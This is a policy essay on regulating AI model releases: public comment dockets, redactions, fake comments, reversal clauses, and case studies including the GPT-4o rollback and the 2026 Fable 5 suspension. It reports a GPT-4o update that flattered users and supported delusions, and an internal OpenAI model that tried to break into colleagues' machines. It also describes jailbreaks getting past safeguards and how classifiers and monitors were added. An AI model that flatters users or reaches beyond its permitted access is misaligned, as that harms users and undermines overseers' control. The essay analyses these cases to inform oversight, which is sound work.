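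The European Union published drafts of its Code of Practice. The Commission began with an open consultation in the summer of 2024, which drew nearly 430 submissions. Independent experts then wrote three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and participants commented on each one. The safety and security chapter went from 16 commitments in the third draft to 10 in the final code, partly because some were merged. Companies and governments were also lobbying, so the comments can't explain the whole reduction. Campaign groups complained that AI developers got separate workshops with the drafters.

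Developers have run their own public consultations on how models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. An experimental model trained on the results showed less social bias than a comparison model and performed about as well on language and mathematics. Anthropic later used one principle from this work, on respect for disability rights, in training Claude 3.

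In August 2025, OpenAI's collective alignment project reported on a survey of more than 1,000 people in several countries. Participants ranked possible answers to sensitive requests, and OpenAI compared their preferences with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI found broad agreement and changed some passages of the Model Spec where participants disagreed with it. It declined other changes, including one that would have let its models tailor political messages to individuals.

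Participants in these exercises were recruited, which makes the process hard to flood with fake responses and brings in people who would never write to a government agency. But the companies decided which answers to accept and chose the questions, which never included whether to release a model. A regulator could supplement open comments by recruiting a similar panel to discuss a disputed release.

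### What a model docket should contain

A docket is the public file on a decision. The docket for an AI model's release should include enough detail for commenters to find mistakes in the release plan, but no instructions that attackers could use.

| Part of the docket | What to publish | What to withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Test summary | Which dangers the testers looked for, how long they had, the results, and any inconclusive tests | Prompts and methods that would help an attacker |
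| Intended access | Who gets the model and when, which tools it can use, and whether the weights will follow | Names of customers that would become targets |
| Safeguards | What they are meant to block and how much effort it took experts to get past them | Working jailbreaks and filter settings |
| Known failures | What goes wrong, how often, how serious it is, and what remains unfixed | Steps for reproducing a dangerous failure |
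| Withdrawal plan | What would trigger a withdrawal, who decides, which older version returns, and how much warning users get | Security details of the backup systems |

Developers' published safety reports already contain much of the first, third and fourth parts, so developers should have little extra to write. The main difference is that the docket would appear before the release. The last part may produce the most useful comments. For example, a hospital that runs its appointment system on the model could explain that it needs ten days to switch to an older version, not the one day the plan allows.

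The agency should also ask a few specific questions, because a broad one like "Should this model be released?" encourages people to reply with slogans. For example, it could ask which systems would fail if the model became unavailable overnight, which a utility engineer can answer in a page. The agency could also ask whether the tests missed a common use, and whether similar models have failed in ways that the developer doesn't list.

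Public comment adds work but need not lengthen the 60-day review described earlier. The docket could open with the developer's own results when the review begins and take comments for 30 days, leaving the testers time to follow up on good leads before the retest. The agency could add a summary of its own findings around day 36 and allow a week for short replies. The official would answer the significant comments in the written reasons for the decision.

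### Who checks what is left out

Developers who choose their own redactions will tend to remove anything embarrassing. The Institute for Security and Technology makes this criticism of OpenAI's blueprint, which would let companies redact their reports to protect security and trade secrets. The Institute considers those categories broad enough to cover almost anything. It recommends filing an unredacted copy with a regulator and having someone rule on disputed redactions.

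The European rules on genetically modified organisms are stricter. A 2019 amendment to the directive lists the kinds of information that may stay confidential. The company must show that disclosure could seriously harm its interests, and the authority decides whether to keep the information confidential. In the United States, the EPA must check at least a quarter of most types of confidentiality claims about chemicals. An agency that reviews about 18 AI models a year could check every redaction.

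Who reviews a secrecy claim should depend on the reason for it. The agency's technical staff can judge whether a detail would help someone build a weapon and, if so, replace it with a general description. For a trade secret, the developer should have to explain how disclosure would cause harm, and an official outside the testing team should decide within five working days. Even when the details of a serious failure are withheld, the public should be told that it occurred.

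Public comment is harder when test results are classified, because neither the public nor most judges can see the evidence. The law could require an inspector general with the necessary clearance to confirm that the public summary doesn't mislead. People would still have to trust one official, but not one who ran the tests or wants the model released.

The completeness check before the review should also cover the docket. This would give developers that want a quick decision a reason to claim fewer secrets.

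When NTIA consulted on policy, it sensibly warned people not to send confidential information, because it would generally post comments unchanged. But the most valuable comment on a model might be a working jailbreak, so the agency running the comment period would need a private channel for such reports. It could announce that it had received one, and later say whether the developer had fixed the problem.

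### Campaigns, fake comments and delay

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally, and received more than 22 million comments. An investigation by New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband companies funded a campaign that produced about 8.5 million of the fake comments in support of the repeal, most of them in the names of real people who had not agreed. A college student submitted more than 7.7 million opposing it, using invented names.

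The FCC repealed the rules that December. In 2019 an appeals court upheld most of the repeal but sent part of it back to the agency, because the agency had not dealt with the risk to public safety. Santa Clara County in California, whose fire department depends on internet connections in emergencies, was among those who raised this risk. The millions of form letters had no such effect, since the number of comments on each side has no legal weight.

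Machine-written comments make the problem worse because each one can be different. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used GPT-2 to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid program and submitted them to a federal website. They made up more than half of the 1,810 comments received. Weiss told the agency what he had done so that it could disregard his comments. In a separate test, people did no better than chance at telling such comments from human ones. GPT-2 was much weaker than current models, so an agency should now assume that it can't identify machine-written text by reading it.

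An agency that doesn't count comments as votes is less vulnerable to fake ones. It can sort comments by argument, using software for the first pass, and answer each argument once, no matter how many people or programs submitted it. Invented evidence is a greater danger than invented opinion, because a false report that a model had helped someone make a toxin could take the testers days to investigate. The agency should ask for the model version, the prompts and the full output so it can try to reproduce the result. It should also privately verify the identity of anyone who reports an incident it can't reproduce.

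Well-funded groups can also overwhelm an agency with lengthy comments, a tactic that Levin mentions among the main drawbacks of the duty to respond. A rival developer could file thousands of pages on the last day. Limiting each comment to 20 pages, and requiring the agency to answer only what is in those pages, would mostly prevent this.

The ordinary workload looks manageable. If each model drew 332 comments, as the open-weights consultation did, and each comment took an hour to read and sort, four people could finish in about two weeks. Eighteen models a year would occupy about three full-time staff. That is a noticeable burden for an agency with 33 people, but much smaller than the burden of testing. A model with hundreds of millions of users could attract far more comments, and the agency would then have to rely on software and sampling.

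Lawsuits could cause longer delays than the comments. After *Ohio v. EPA*, an opponent might search the docket for one point the agency didn't answer and ask a court to stop the release. For a hosted model, the law could let the court order the agency to answer properly while the model stays available, unless the challenger shows a likelihood of serious harm. This wouldn't work for open weights, because no court order can recall them once they are published. The agency could instead require a gap of perhaps ten days between its decision and the publication of the weights, so that anyone with a serious objection has time to go to court.

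### How much comment would add

The best argument for public comment is that people who have to live with a decision are owed a chance to object and an explanation if their objection is rejected. Levin collects several versions of this argument and adds that having to respond makes officials consider options they might otherwise have ignored. The argument is especially strong for AI because the main alternatives to public comment so far are a company's private decision and a federal framework that the public can't read.

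Public comment doesn't give everyone an equal say. Levin describes work by the legal scholar Jonathan Weinberg, who found that officials listen most closely to industry and other experienced participants. Weinberg still thinks the process improves decisions and makes them more legitimate, though he doesn't think it amounts to democracy. An AI agency could reduce the imbalance slightly by funding technical help for groups such as patient organizations and small utilities.

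The case that public comment would make models safer is weaker. People who have only read a summary lack the skill and access needed to find a jailbreak or a hidden capability. The precedents offer no good evidence that public comments regularly catch dangers expert reviewers missed. Outsiders are more likely to know about problems in the places where people will use the model, and they would find more if some of them could use it during a limited release.

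A legislature should not use public comment as a reason to shorten testing or to hold back a finished model for months. If it can run only one kind of comment period, it should seek comment on the general rules for release rather than on individual models. How much risk to accept in exchange for a useful model is partly a question of values, on which testers have no special authority, and an answer in the general rules would apply to every later model.

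## Writing and carrying out a reversal clause

Some dangerous models will get through both testing and public comment. Someone then has to decide, perhaps within hours, whether to withdraw a product that millions of people use. A reversal clause should settle as much of that decision as possible beforehand. The last column of the table suggests rules for a hosted model.

| Element | What the clause must settle | Possible rule |
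|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which findings justify a restriction | Serious harm under way, or a flaw that gives users a dangerous ability they can't get from other available models |
| Evidence | How sure officials must be | Credible evidence for a short suspension; a test result that others can reproduce for a longer one |
| Authority | Who can give the order | The developer at any time; otherwise one named official |
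| Speed | How soon access must end | 4 hours in an emergency, 10 days otherwise |
| Scope | Which users, functions and versions it affects | The narrowest measure that removes the danger |
| Appeal | Who can challenge the order, and how quickly | The developer or a dependent customer, with a ruling in 7 days |
| Return | What ends the restriction | Tests, named in the order, that the repaired model must pass |

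A developer shouldn't need permission to withdraw its own model. It also shouldn't have to repeat the testing period to go back to a version that has already passed review, because the delay might lead it to leave a flawed update running.

How sure officials must be that a danger is real before suspending a model depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Let C be the daily loss to users from a suspension, H the daily harm the suspension would prevent if the danger is real, and p the chance that it is real. Suspending the model is worthwhile if pH > C, or p > C/H. If H is 20 times C, any chance above 5 percent is enough.

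H includes only the harm that a suspension would prevent. If attackers can get the same help from another company's model, H may be smaller than C, and the suspension would then do more harm than good even if the flaw is real. Weak evidence can justify a short suspension while officials investigate, but they should have stronger evidence after several months.

### Measures short of full withdrawal

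O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, sort the ways of restricting a released model into five groups.

| What the developer restricts | Examples | A problem it would suit |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Block some accounts, or admit only vetted ones | A few customers are misusing the model |
| Frequency | Limit prompts or tool calls per hour | Propaganda or automated attacks that depend on volume |
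| Functions | Filter answers, shorten the text the model can work with, stop customers from fine-tuning it | The model gives out designs for dangerous pathogens |
| Uses | Ban high-stakes applications, disconnect tools | The model is unreliable when it controls equipment |
| All access | Remove the model from the market, cut its power or delete it | The danger affects every use, or nobody knows the cause |

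Developers can combine these measures, for example by limiting most customers to a few prompts an hour while emergency services keep normal access. But exceptions can be a weakness. In one scenario that O'Brien and colleagues describe, a company disconnects even its trusted customers because attackers could break into their accounts. None of these measures works on open-weight models, so the paper doesn't cover those models.

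Some restrictions have to be automatic. A filter must stop a pathogen design before the user sees it, because human review an hour later would be too late. Automatic shutdowns are riskier, since an overly sensitive trigger will cut off users for no reason, and staff who see too many false alarms stop taking alarms seriously.

People also need the authority to act when their superiors are unavailable. O'Brien and colleagues imagine that a model starts hijacking other users' requests while the chief executive is asleep, and the leader of the security team shuts it down without asking anyone. They compare this shared authority to Toyota's production line, which any worker could stop by pulling a cord. A clause could let any one of several named people suspend a model but require two of them to agree before it returns.

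### What must be ready before an emergency

A rollback needs an older version of the model that still works. The developer has to keep that version's files, its safeguards and the software that runs it, and should know whether it has the same flaw as the withdrawn version. The developer also needs enough computing capacity. The chips that ran the withdrawn model can run its predecessor, but the developer has to switch them over in stages while users keep sending requests. A regulator could require a practice switch twice a year, with a small share of real traffic.

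Businesses that depend on the model also need a fallback, such as the older version, ordinary software or human staff. O'Brien and colleagues recommend agreeing on it in advance and contacting safety-critical customers first in an emergency. They also warn that in some fields, a fallback may be riskier than relying less heavily on AI from the start. A developer that has promised customers uninterrupted service may feel pressure to bring back a dangerous model, so the contract should make an exception for safety withdrawals. It should also specify who gets a refund.

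A developer may be unable to change or disable copies of a model that run on someone else's systems. When the Defense Department blacklisted Anthropic in early 2026, one reason it gave was that the company might disable its models in the middle of a military operation. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), nobody now disputes that Anthropic can't do this. Once the department has tested and installed a version of Claude, Anthropic can't change it or switch it off.

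That is reassuring for military commanders, but it means a reversal order to Anthropic alone would leave those copies running. The same issue arises with cloud companies that host a model for its developer. The clause should therefore bind everyone who runs a covered model, and the developer should keep a list of them.

### OpenAI's rollback of a GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that it supported delusions and destructive ideas.

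OpenAI monitored early use and by Sunday, April 27, had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's system prompt, which eased much of the problem. On Monday it started a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults. The episode lasted about five days, at a time when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

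OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the update was released despite its flaws. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes weakened the signal that had limited flattery. The model did well on automated tests, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users in a small trial liked it.

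People often enjoy flattery, so a trial that measured whether users liked the model was almost certain to miss this flaw. A longer trial of the same kind would have produced the same wrong result and made it look more reliable. The expert testers were right, but they had only an impression to offer as evidence, and the trial results were favorable.

Afterward, OpenAI said that problems with a model's behavior, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could now block a release even without a precise measurement. It added tests for flattery and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. It also promised to announce even small updates and list their known limitations, which it had not done for this update.

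OpenAI's first report, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI disclosed its testers' doubts only in a second report, three days later. A reversal clause should therefore require a quick notice at the time and a full report a few weeks later.

A government agency would probably have been too slow to help here. It could have contributed most by making sure OpenAI had a working older version and was free to use it.

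### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu without warning. Many users objected, some because they had built their work around the older model and others because they had grown attached to its personality. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, after about two weeks' notice.

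The August removal was a product decision, and OpenAI lost little by reversing it. A regulator that withdraws a popular model for safety reasons should expect similar protests, and it can't treat them as evidence that the model is safe. But the protests show how much people depend on the model, which helps determine how much notice they need. A developer that wants to retire an old model can give several weeks' notice. In an emergency, there may only be time to move people to a substitute.

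### A pause and partial return inside OpenAI

In 2026 OpenAI paused an unreleased model that a limited number of its employees were using. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the model, which was built to work on difficult tasks for a long time and behaved in ways that the tests before deployment had not covered. In one incident, which OpenAI rated as low in severity, the model noticed that a resource was missing, began exploring other machines, and tried unsuccessfully to get into some that belonged to other employees.

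OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to take fewer unwanted actions and added a monitor that follows a series of actions instead of judging each one separately. It also gave employees more control over what the model was doing. After testing these changes, OpenAI restored limited access.

Regulators could copy this sequence by turning the failure that caused a suspension into a test, which the repaired model has to pass before a small group gets access again. It should also face versions of the test that the developer hasn't seen. In this case OpenAI judged its own repair, which is reasonable for an internal model with minor faults but would not be enough for a public model that the government had suspended.

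### Claude Fable 5, from release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 was for everyone and had safeguards meant to block dangerous cybersecurity tasks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

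Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards within days. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else, and they urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The White House then asked the National Security Agency to help review the finding. *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable* (2026) reports that the agency replied that the safeguards could be removed.

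Officials called Anthropic at 1 p.m. on Friday, June 12, and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, a company source told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). The models were still up at 5:21 p.m., when Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. By about 10 p.m. it had taken both offline. Fable 5 had been available for a little over three days.

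The letter required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to the models, "until further notice", and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). It did not order Anthropic to shut the models down. US export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export. The order therefore covered foreign nationals in the US, even Anthropic's own employees, such as a Canadian engineer in California.

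Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it had to either shut out everyone or risk breaking the law whenever a foreigner logged in. An order about foreign access therefore led Anthropic to withdraw the model worldwide, including from American hospitals and banks.

### What the government and Anthropic dispute

The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic had a chance to avoid the order. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that David Sacks, who advises the administration, said officials had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and he refused. A senior White House official called the order a last resort after hours of "begging", according to a Politico report cited in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's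 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes another official blaming the company's "recklessness". A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call contained no details and that the company never refused to fix anything.

Both accounts could be partly true. Anthropic argued that day that the flaw was minor, and officials who believed it was serious may have taken this as a refusal. A written notice stating the flaw, the evidence and the deadline would have removed most of the doubt about what each side knew.

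Anthropic and the government also disagree about how the release began. Anthropic says the government explicitly approved it, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), while an official complained that the company had known a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway. If officials did approve the release, they should have had to say what they had learned since. A government should be free to change its mind about a model, but only on new evidence, because otherwise passing a review is worth very little to a developer.

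The technical dispute is about what the jailbreak added. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tried, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit. Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions ordinary defenders ask. But Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the model's full cyber abilities.

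Anthropic's tests are the most detailed public evidence, and they suggest that the suspension prevented little harm. But Anthropic has the most to gain from that conclusion, and the NSA's reasoning is known only through unnamed people. The NSA may have shown that users could get past the safeguards without showing that they could reach the most dangerous abilities. Anthropic also says that CAISI researchers examined both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That is hard to reconcile with an emergency order, although a strong safeguard can still have a serious flaw.

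The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* connects the order to fears that China could use or copy the model. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had been alarmed to find that Anthropic's list of Mythos users included a South Korean telecommunications company they suspected of ties to China. If Chinese access was the main concern, fixing the jailbreak would not have resolved it, and Anthropic needed to be told that.

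### The new classifier and its false alarms

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington and trained a new classifier to block the behavior described in Amazon's report. On June 26 Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption didn't cover Fable 5, so Mythos 5 came back first. That order makes sense because, although Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, only vetted organizations could use it.

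On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by them, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, a little over 18 days after switching it off.

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but that figure doesn't cover other techniques. If exactly 99 percent of attempts failed and each attempt was independent, someone who tried 100 times would still have about a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once, but would also be easier to catch. Anthropic says the few answers that get through may not contain enough detail to help an attacker.

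The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and sends them to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic gave no rate for these false alarms, but they can be common when attacks are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one coding request in 10,000 comes from an attacker, and a classifier blocks 99 percent of those and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the rest. Out of a million requests, it would block 99 attacks and about 10,000 legitimate requests.

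*Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained within days that Fable 5 had become worse at coding and refused basic questions about biology. The publisher discloses that its founder sits on Amazon's board. The complaints are anecdotal, but they point to a problem for users that a regulator could easily ignore. The tests for a model's return should therefore include harmless requests, with a limit on how many it may refuse.

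### How the order compares with a written clause

| Element | What happened in June 2026 | What a clause could have required |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A reported jailbreak, with no published threshold | A threshold based on what the jailbreak adds to existing tools |
| Evidence | No specific details in the letter | A written summary and a test that Anthropic could repeat |
| Authority | The Commerce Secretary, with several other agencies involved | One official responsible for safety withdrawals |
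| Speed | Under 5 hours from the letter to the shutdown | About the same |
| Scope | All foreign nationals, and in practice everyone | A limit on the affected functions, if that was enough |
| Appeal | A license application or an ordinary lawsuit | A ruling within a week |
| Return | No published conditions | Named tests and a date for review |

The order at least cut off access in one evening, which would have been a considerable achievement if the danger had been real and unique to these models.

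The scope is harder to defend. Anthropic already had classifiers that blocked some requests, so it could perhaps have blocked all security-related coding for a few days while both sides examined Amazon's report. This would have inconvenienced programmers but left the model available to everyone else. Export law was poorly suited to such a narrow measure because it regulates who receives a technology, whereas the problem was what the model would do for them.

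The legal basis was also weak. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter relied on powers to control emerging technologies and to keep goods from foreign military intelligence services. But the department had advised companies since 2009 that using software remotely was not an export, and a bill to extend its authority to remote access was still pending in Congress. The department often sends such private letters about chip shipments to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

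Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick on June 18. In their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), they asked, among other things, whether other models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the flaw, and who could decide to restore access. A reversal clause would have specified in advance who could make that decision.

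Anthropic has proposed making the trigger clearer with a scale for scoring jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale covers four things: how far a jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Going by Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on at least the first. The scale is a sensible starting point for a regulator, but the companies whose models it would grade shouldn't set the score that leads to a suspension.

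### Makena and the burden of proof

Officials took Fable 5 off the market and argued about the evidence afterward, whereas the drug Makena came off the market only after four years of argument.

The FDA approved Makena in February 2011 to reduce the risk of premature birth. The agency relied on a trial with 463 women and required the manufacturer to confirm the benefit in a second trial. That trial had about 1,700 women, and the results came out in March 2019. About 11.0 percent of the women who received the drug gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5 percent of those who received a placebo, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

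An advisory committee voted 9 to 7 for withdrawal that October, and a year later the FDA's drug center formally proposed it. The manufacturer asked for a hearing, arguing that the second trial, conducted largely in Russia and Ukraine, had enrolled women at lower risk than typical American patients. At the hearing in October 2022, advisers voted 14 to 1 against the drug, and the FDA withdrew its approval on April 6, 2023.

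The law let the FDA withdraw approval of Makena because its benefit hadn't been confirmed, without showing that the drug was harmful. But the drug stayed on sale while the manufacturer contested the decision, so the company benefited from every delay. Congress sped up the withdrawal procedure in December 2022.

Makena's main fault was that it apparently didn't work, so patients could tolerate a slow process better than if the drug had been toxic. A model that helps people attack power grids can't stay available for four years of hearings. But if a suspended model stays off the market until its developer proves it is safe, the developer may never succeed, since nobody can prove that a model has no jailbreaks.

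The burden of proof could instead shift over time. Officials could suspend a model for 14 days on credible evidence of a flaw. To extend the suspension, they would have to reproduce the flaw and show that it gives users a dangerous ability they couldn't easily get elsewhere. The developer would then have to show that its repair stops the flaw and obvious variations, but not that the model is safe in every respect. Under this rule, the Fable 5 order would have lapsed on June 26 unless the government had met its burden of proof.

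### Keeping the power from being misused

A dispute that began in February over the military use of Claude led some to suspect that the June order was a reprisal. Sacks denied any connection.

In August 2026, the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on the earlier dispute. It found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic, violating the First Amendment, when it designated the company a supply chain risk and barred federal agencies from using its products. That case was about government contracts and doesn't settle anything about Fable 5, but it shows that a court may find a national security claim baseless once the government has to produce its evidence, which in that case was a single four-page memo.

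The judge also held that the government should have heard from Anthropic first. Unless there is a specific reason for urgency, officials who want to label an organization a security risk must notify it, disclose their unclassified evidence and let it reply in writing. A reply would have been useful, because the memo rested largely on the mistaken belief that Anthropic could shut down models already installed on military systems.

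A reversal clause could build on this. If the order can wait a few days, the developer should get the evidence and a chance to answer before it takes effect. In an emergency, the agency could issue the order first and give its reasons within 24 hours, sending any classified details to a judge. Anthropic's own proposal for emergency orders that expire unless a court upholds them would fit this arrangement. To make it much harder to single out one company, the agency should also have to test similar models for the same flaw, and either restrict those that have it or explain why not.

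An expiry date could let a harmful model return just because officials missed a deadline, so the court should be able to grant a short extension when the agency has reproduced the flaw but hasn't finished its work. A second extension should require more evidence than the first.

Customers also need a way to appeal. Legion LegalTech, a startup with employees in Canada, sued the government on June 23 to overturn the Fable 5 order. Legion said in its complaint that each day without the model disrupted its product and left its engineers idle, according to Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable*. Fable 5 had been available to Legion for only three days before the shutdown, so the company may have exaggerated its dependence. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls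 in Law360*, and the court never ruled on whether the order was lawful.

An ordinary lawsuit is too slow for challenging an order that lasts 18 days, so a customer should be able to ask the agency for a temporary exemption and get an answer within two working days. A hospital with no working fallback might keep access to the functions it needs, under closer monitoring. A customer that merely prefers the new model could use the old one until the new one returns.

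## One model taken through three timetables

In this example, a developer finishes a hosted frontier model, with its safeguards in place, on January 4, 2027. Depending on the release rules, the public could start using it in February 2027, March 2027 or June 2030. The model, its users and its flaw are invented, but the figures for how often companies release models and how fast the frontier moves are from 2026.

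### Three release dates

The 75-day rule allows 30 days for testing, 30 for public comment and 15 for replies. The three-year rule allows three years for testing, 90 days for comment and 60 for replies.

| | Present practice | 75-day rule | Three-year rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing ends | February 1, 2027 | February 3, 2027 | January 4, 2030 |
| Comment ends | No comment period | March 5, 2027 | April 4, 2030 |
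| Public release | February 8, 2027 | March 20, 2027 | June 3, 2030 |
| Days from ready to release | 35 | 75 | 1,246 |

The dates for present practice are a guess, because the developer sets them. Suppose the imaginary developer spends four weeks on checks like those OpenAI ran on GPT-6 Astra, including attempts by outsiders to break the model's safeguards. It then gives the model to selected organizations on February 1 and opens it to all customers a week later.

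Another developer might take much longer to release a model publicly. Eight weeks after the first limited release of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave about 150 more organizations access but still withheld it from the public, according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026).

State law requires paperwork from the developer but no waiting period before release. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that large developers must register with New York by January 1, 2027, and that fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois will require independent safety audits. New York has also opened a state testing center, but according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*, it can study only what companies disclose publicly, so it couldn't examine this model in January. These duties may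 not last. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft would override state AI laws.

The three-year test would probably outlast the model's normal commercial life. Anthropic has promised to keep Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, available for at least a year, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). That model's training data ends in June 2026. A model frozen in January 2027 would reach the public in 2030 with no built-in knowledge of the previous three years, including any software flaws discovered in that time. If the developer retrained it to fill the gap, reviewers would have to repeat some of the tests.

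### A flaw that appears after two months

Suppose the model encourages people with long-term illnesses, over dozens of conversations, to stop taking their medicine. Each answer looks reasonable on its own, so ordinary tests miss the pattern. Two months after wide release, doctors notice that more patients are ending up in the hospital. By then 100 million people have used the model, and one in 1,000 of them has needed hospital treatment as a result.

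| Rule | Doctors notice the flaw | People exposed by then | Hospital cases by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present practice | April 8, 2027 | 100 million | 100,000 |
| 75-day rule | May 20, 2027 | 100 million | 100,000 |
| Three-year rule, closed testing | August 3, 2030 | 100 million | 100,000 |

The three-year rule postpones the harm but doesn't reduce it, because no patients use the model during a closed test. Testers could find the flaw by simulating months of conversation with one person. The simulation might take only a week, but testers have to think of running it, and three years gives them more chances to do so.

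A thirty-day comment period is long enough for a pharmacists' association to ask whether anyone has checked how the model talks to patients over several months. The association couldn't show that the flaw existed, but its question could lead the official to require a simulation or closer monitoring after release.

Once doctors notice the flaw, a reversal can do the same things under all three rules. It stops new conversations with the flawed model. Because the model is hosted, the developer can also find and warn the users who discussed their medicines, if it has kept the records. The warning matters most for people who have stopped their treatment but aren't yet ill, because it can't undo a stroke that has already happened.

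The rules differ in who can start a rollback. Today, the company can switch to an older version in about a day, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. It may also dispute the evidence, since hospital visits rise for many reasons. State incident rules target catastrophes and might not apply to a gradual rise in illness. California's advisers recommended in November letting the state order an emergency shutdown, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), but this is only a proposal.

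With a reversal clause like the one suggested earlier, an official could order a restriction, perhaps just a block on advice about medicines, that takes effect within 10 days. If the flaw sends another 2,000 people a day to the hospital, there would be 20,000 cases in those 10 days. If the company argued for two months, the delay would add about 120,000.

Two months is also long enough for many customers to have switched to another model. TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models* (2026) reports that, in data from Vercel, a company that connects software developers to AI models, use of a typical model peaks within four weeks and has a half-life of about six. If use peaked at four weeks and then halved every six, it would be at about 60 percent of its peak after two months. Vercel's customers are software teams, and patients probably switch less often. Still, some users would be on the next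 model, which may have the same flaw, so the order should cover every version that fails the same test.

### The three-year rule with phased permission

Phased permission would give the public access before the three years end, and would probably expose far fewer people to the flaw. This version extends the earlier two-year example to three years.

| Phase | Starts | Users | Hospital cases after two months, without a repair |
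|---|---|---|---|
| Testers only | January 4, 2027 | Very few | 0 |
| Vetted professionals | July 4, 2027 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Verified customers | January 4, 2028 | 100,000 | 100 |
| Public, without the riskiest functions | January 4, 2029 | 100 million | 100,000 |
| Full release | January 4, 2030 | 100 million | 100,000 |

The comment and reply periods could start on August 7, 2028, and run during the last 150 days of the verified-customer phase. This would not lengthen the timetable, and the official would hear from the public before most people got the model. Some commenters would already have used it for months.

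Researchers could find the flaw around March 4, 2028, after exposing about 100,000 people instead of 100 million. Suppose 50 of the 100,000 would have gone to the hospital for similar reasons anyway. The flaw would add 100 cases, tripling the number, and researchers following these users should notice. But if the flaw were ten times rarer, it would add only 10 cases. The normal number can easily vary by about 7 between periods, so researchers might dismiss the rise as chance, and the flaw would reach the public. To find the flaw, researchers would also need early users with long-term illnesses.

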